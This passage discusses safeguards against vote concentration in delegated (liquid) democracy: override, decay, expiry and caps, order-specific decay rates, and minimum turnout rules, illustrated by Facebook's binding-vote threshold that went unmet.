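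Override is the strongest of the three because votes that delegates lose can go to the other side, but it fails on orders nobody notices. Decay still works on those orders because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Expiry is in between, since a reminder every six months may lead some people to reconsider a delegate even if they miss every order. A system could use all three, but a celebrity whose 80,000 direct followers renew their delegations every year and ignore dull orders would still have about 64,000 votes. Only a cap would reduce that total much further, and the celebrity could recover some of the loss through allies.

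Designers could also vary α by type of order. Routine orders could have no decay, so that delegated votes counted in full, while orders about the voting rules could have an α of 0, so that only direct votes counted. A coalition then could not use delegated votes on the orders most useful for capture. But 50,001 of the 100,000 people who vote directly in the invented electorate could change the rules for everyone, unless the change also required a minimum turnout.

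If an order needed at least 300,000 direct votes to pass, one that nobody noticed would fail, so low attention would protect the existing rules. The minimum would work only if the system enforced it. Facebook had promised that its users' vote would be binding if 30 per cent of them took part. Only 0.3 per cent did, and three quarters of those preferred the new terms. The company adopted the terms even though turnout was below the minimum.
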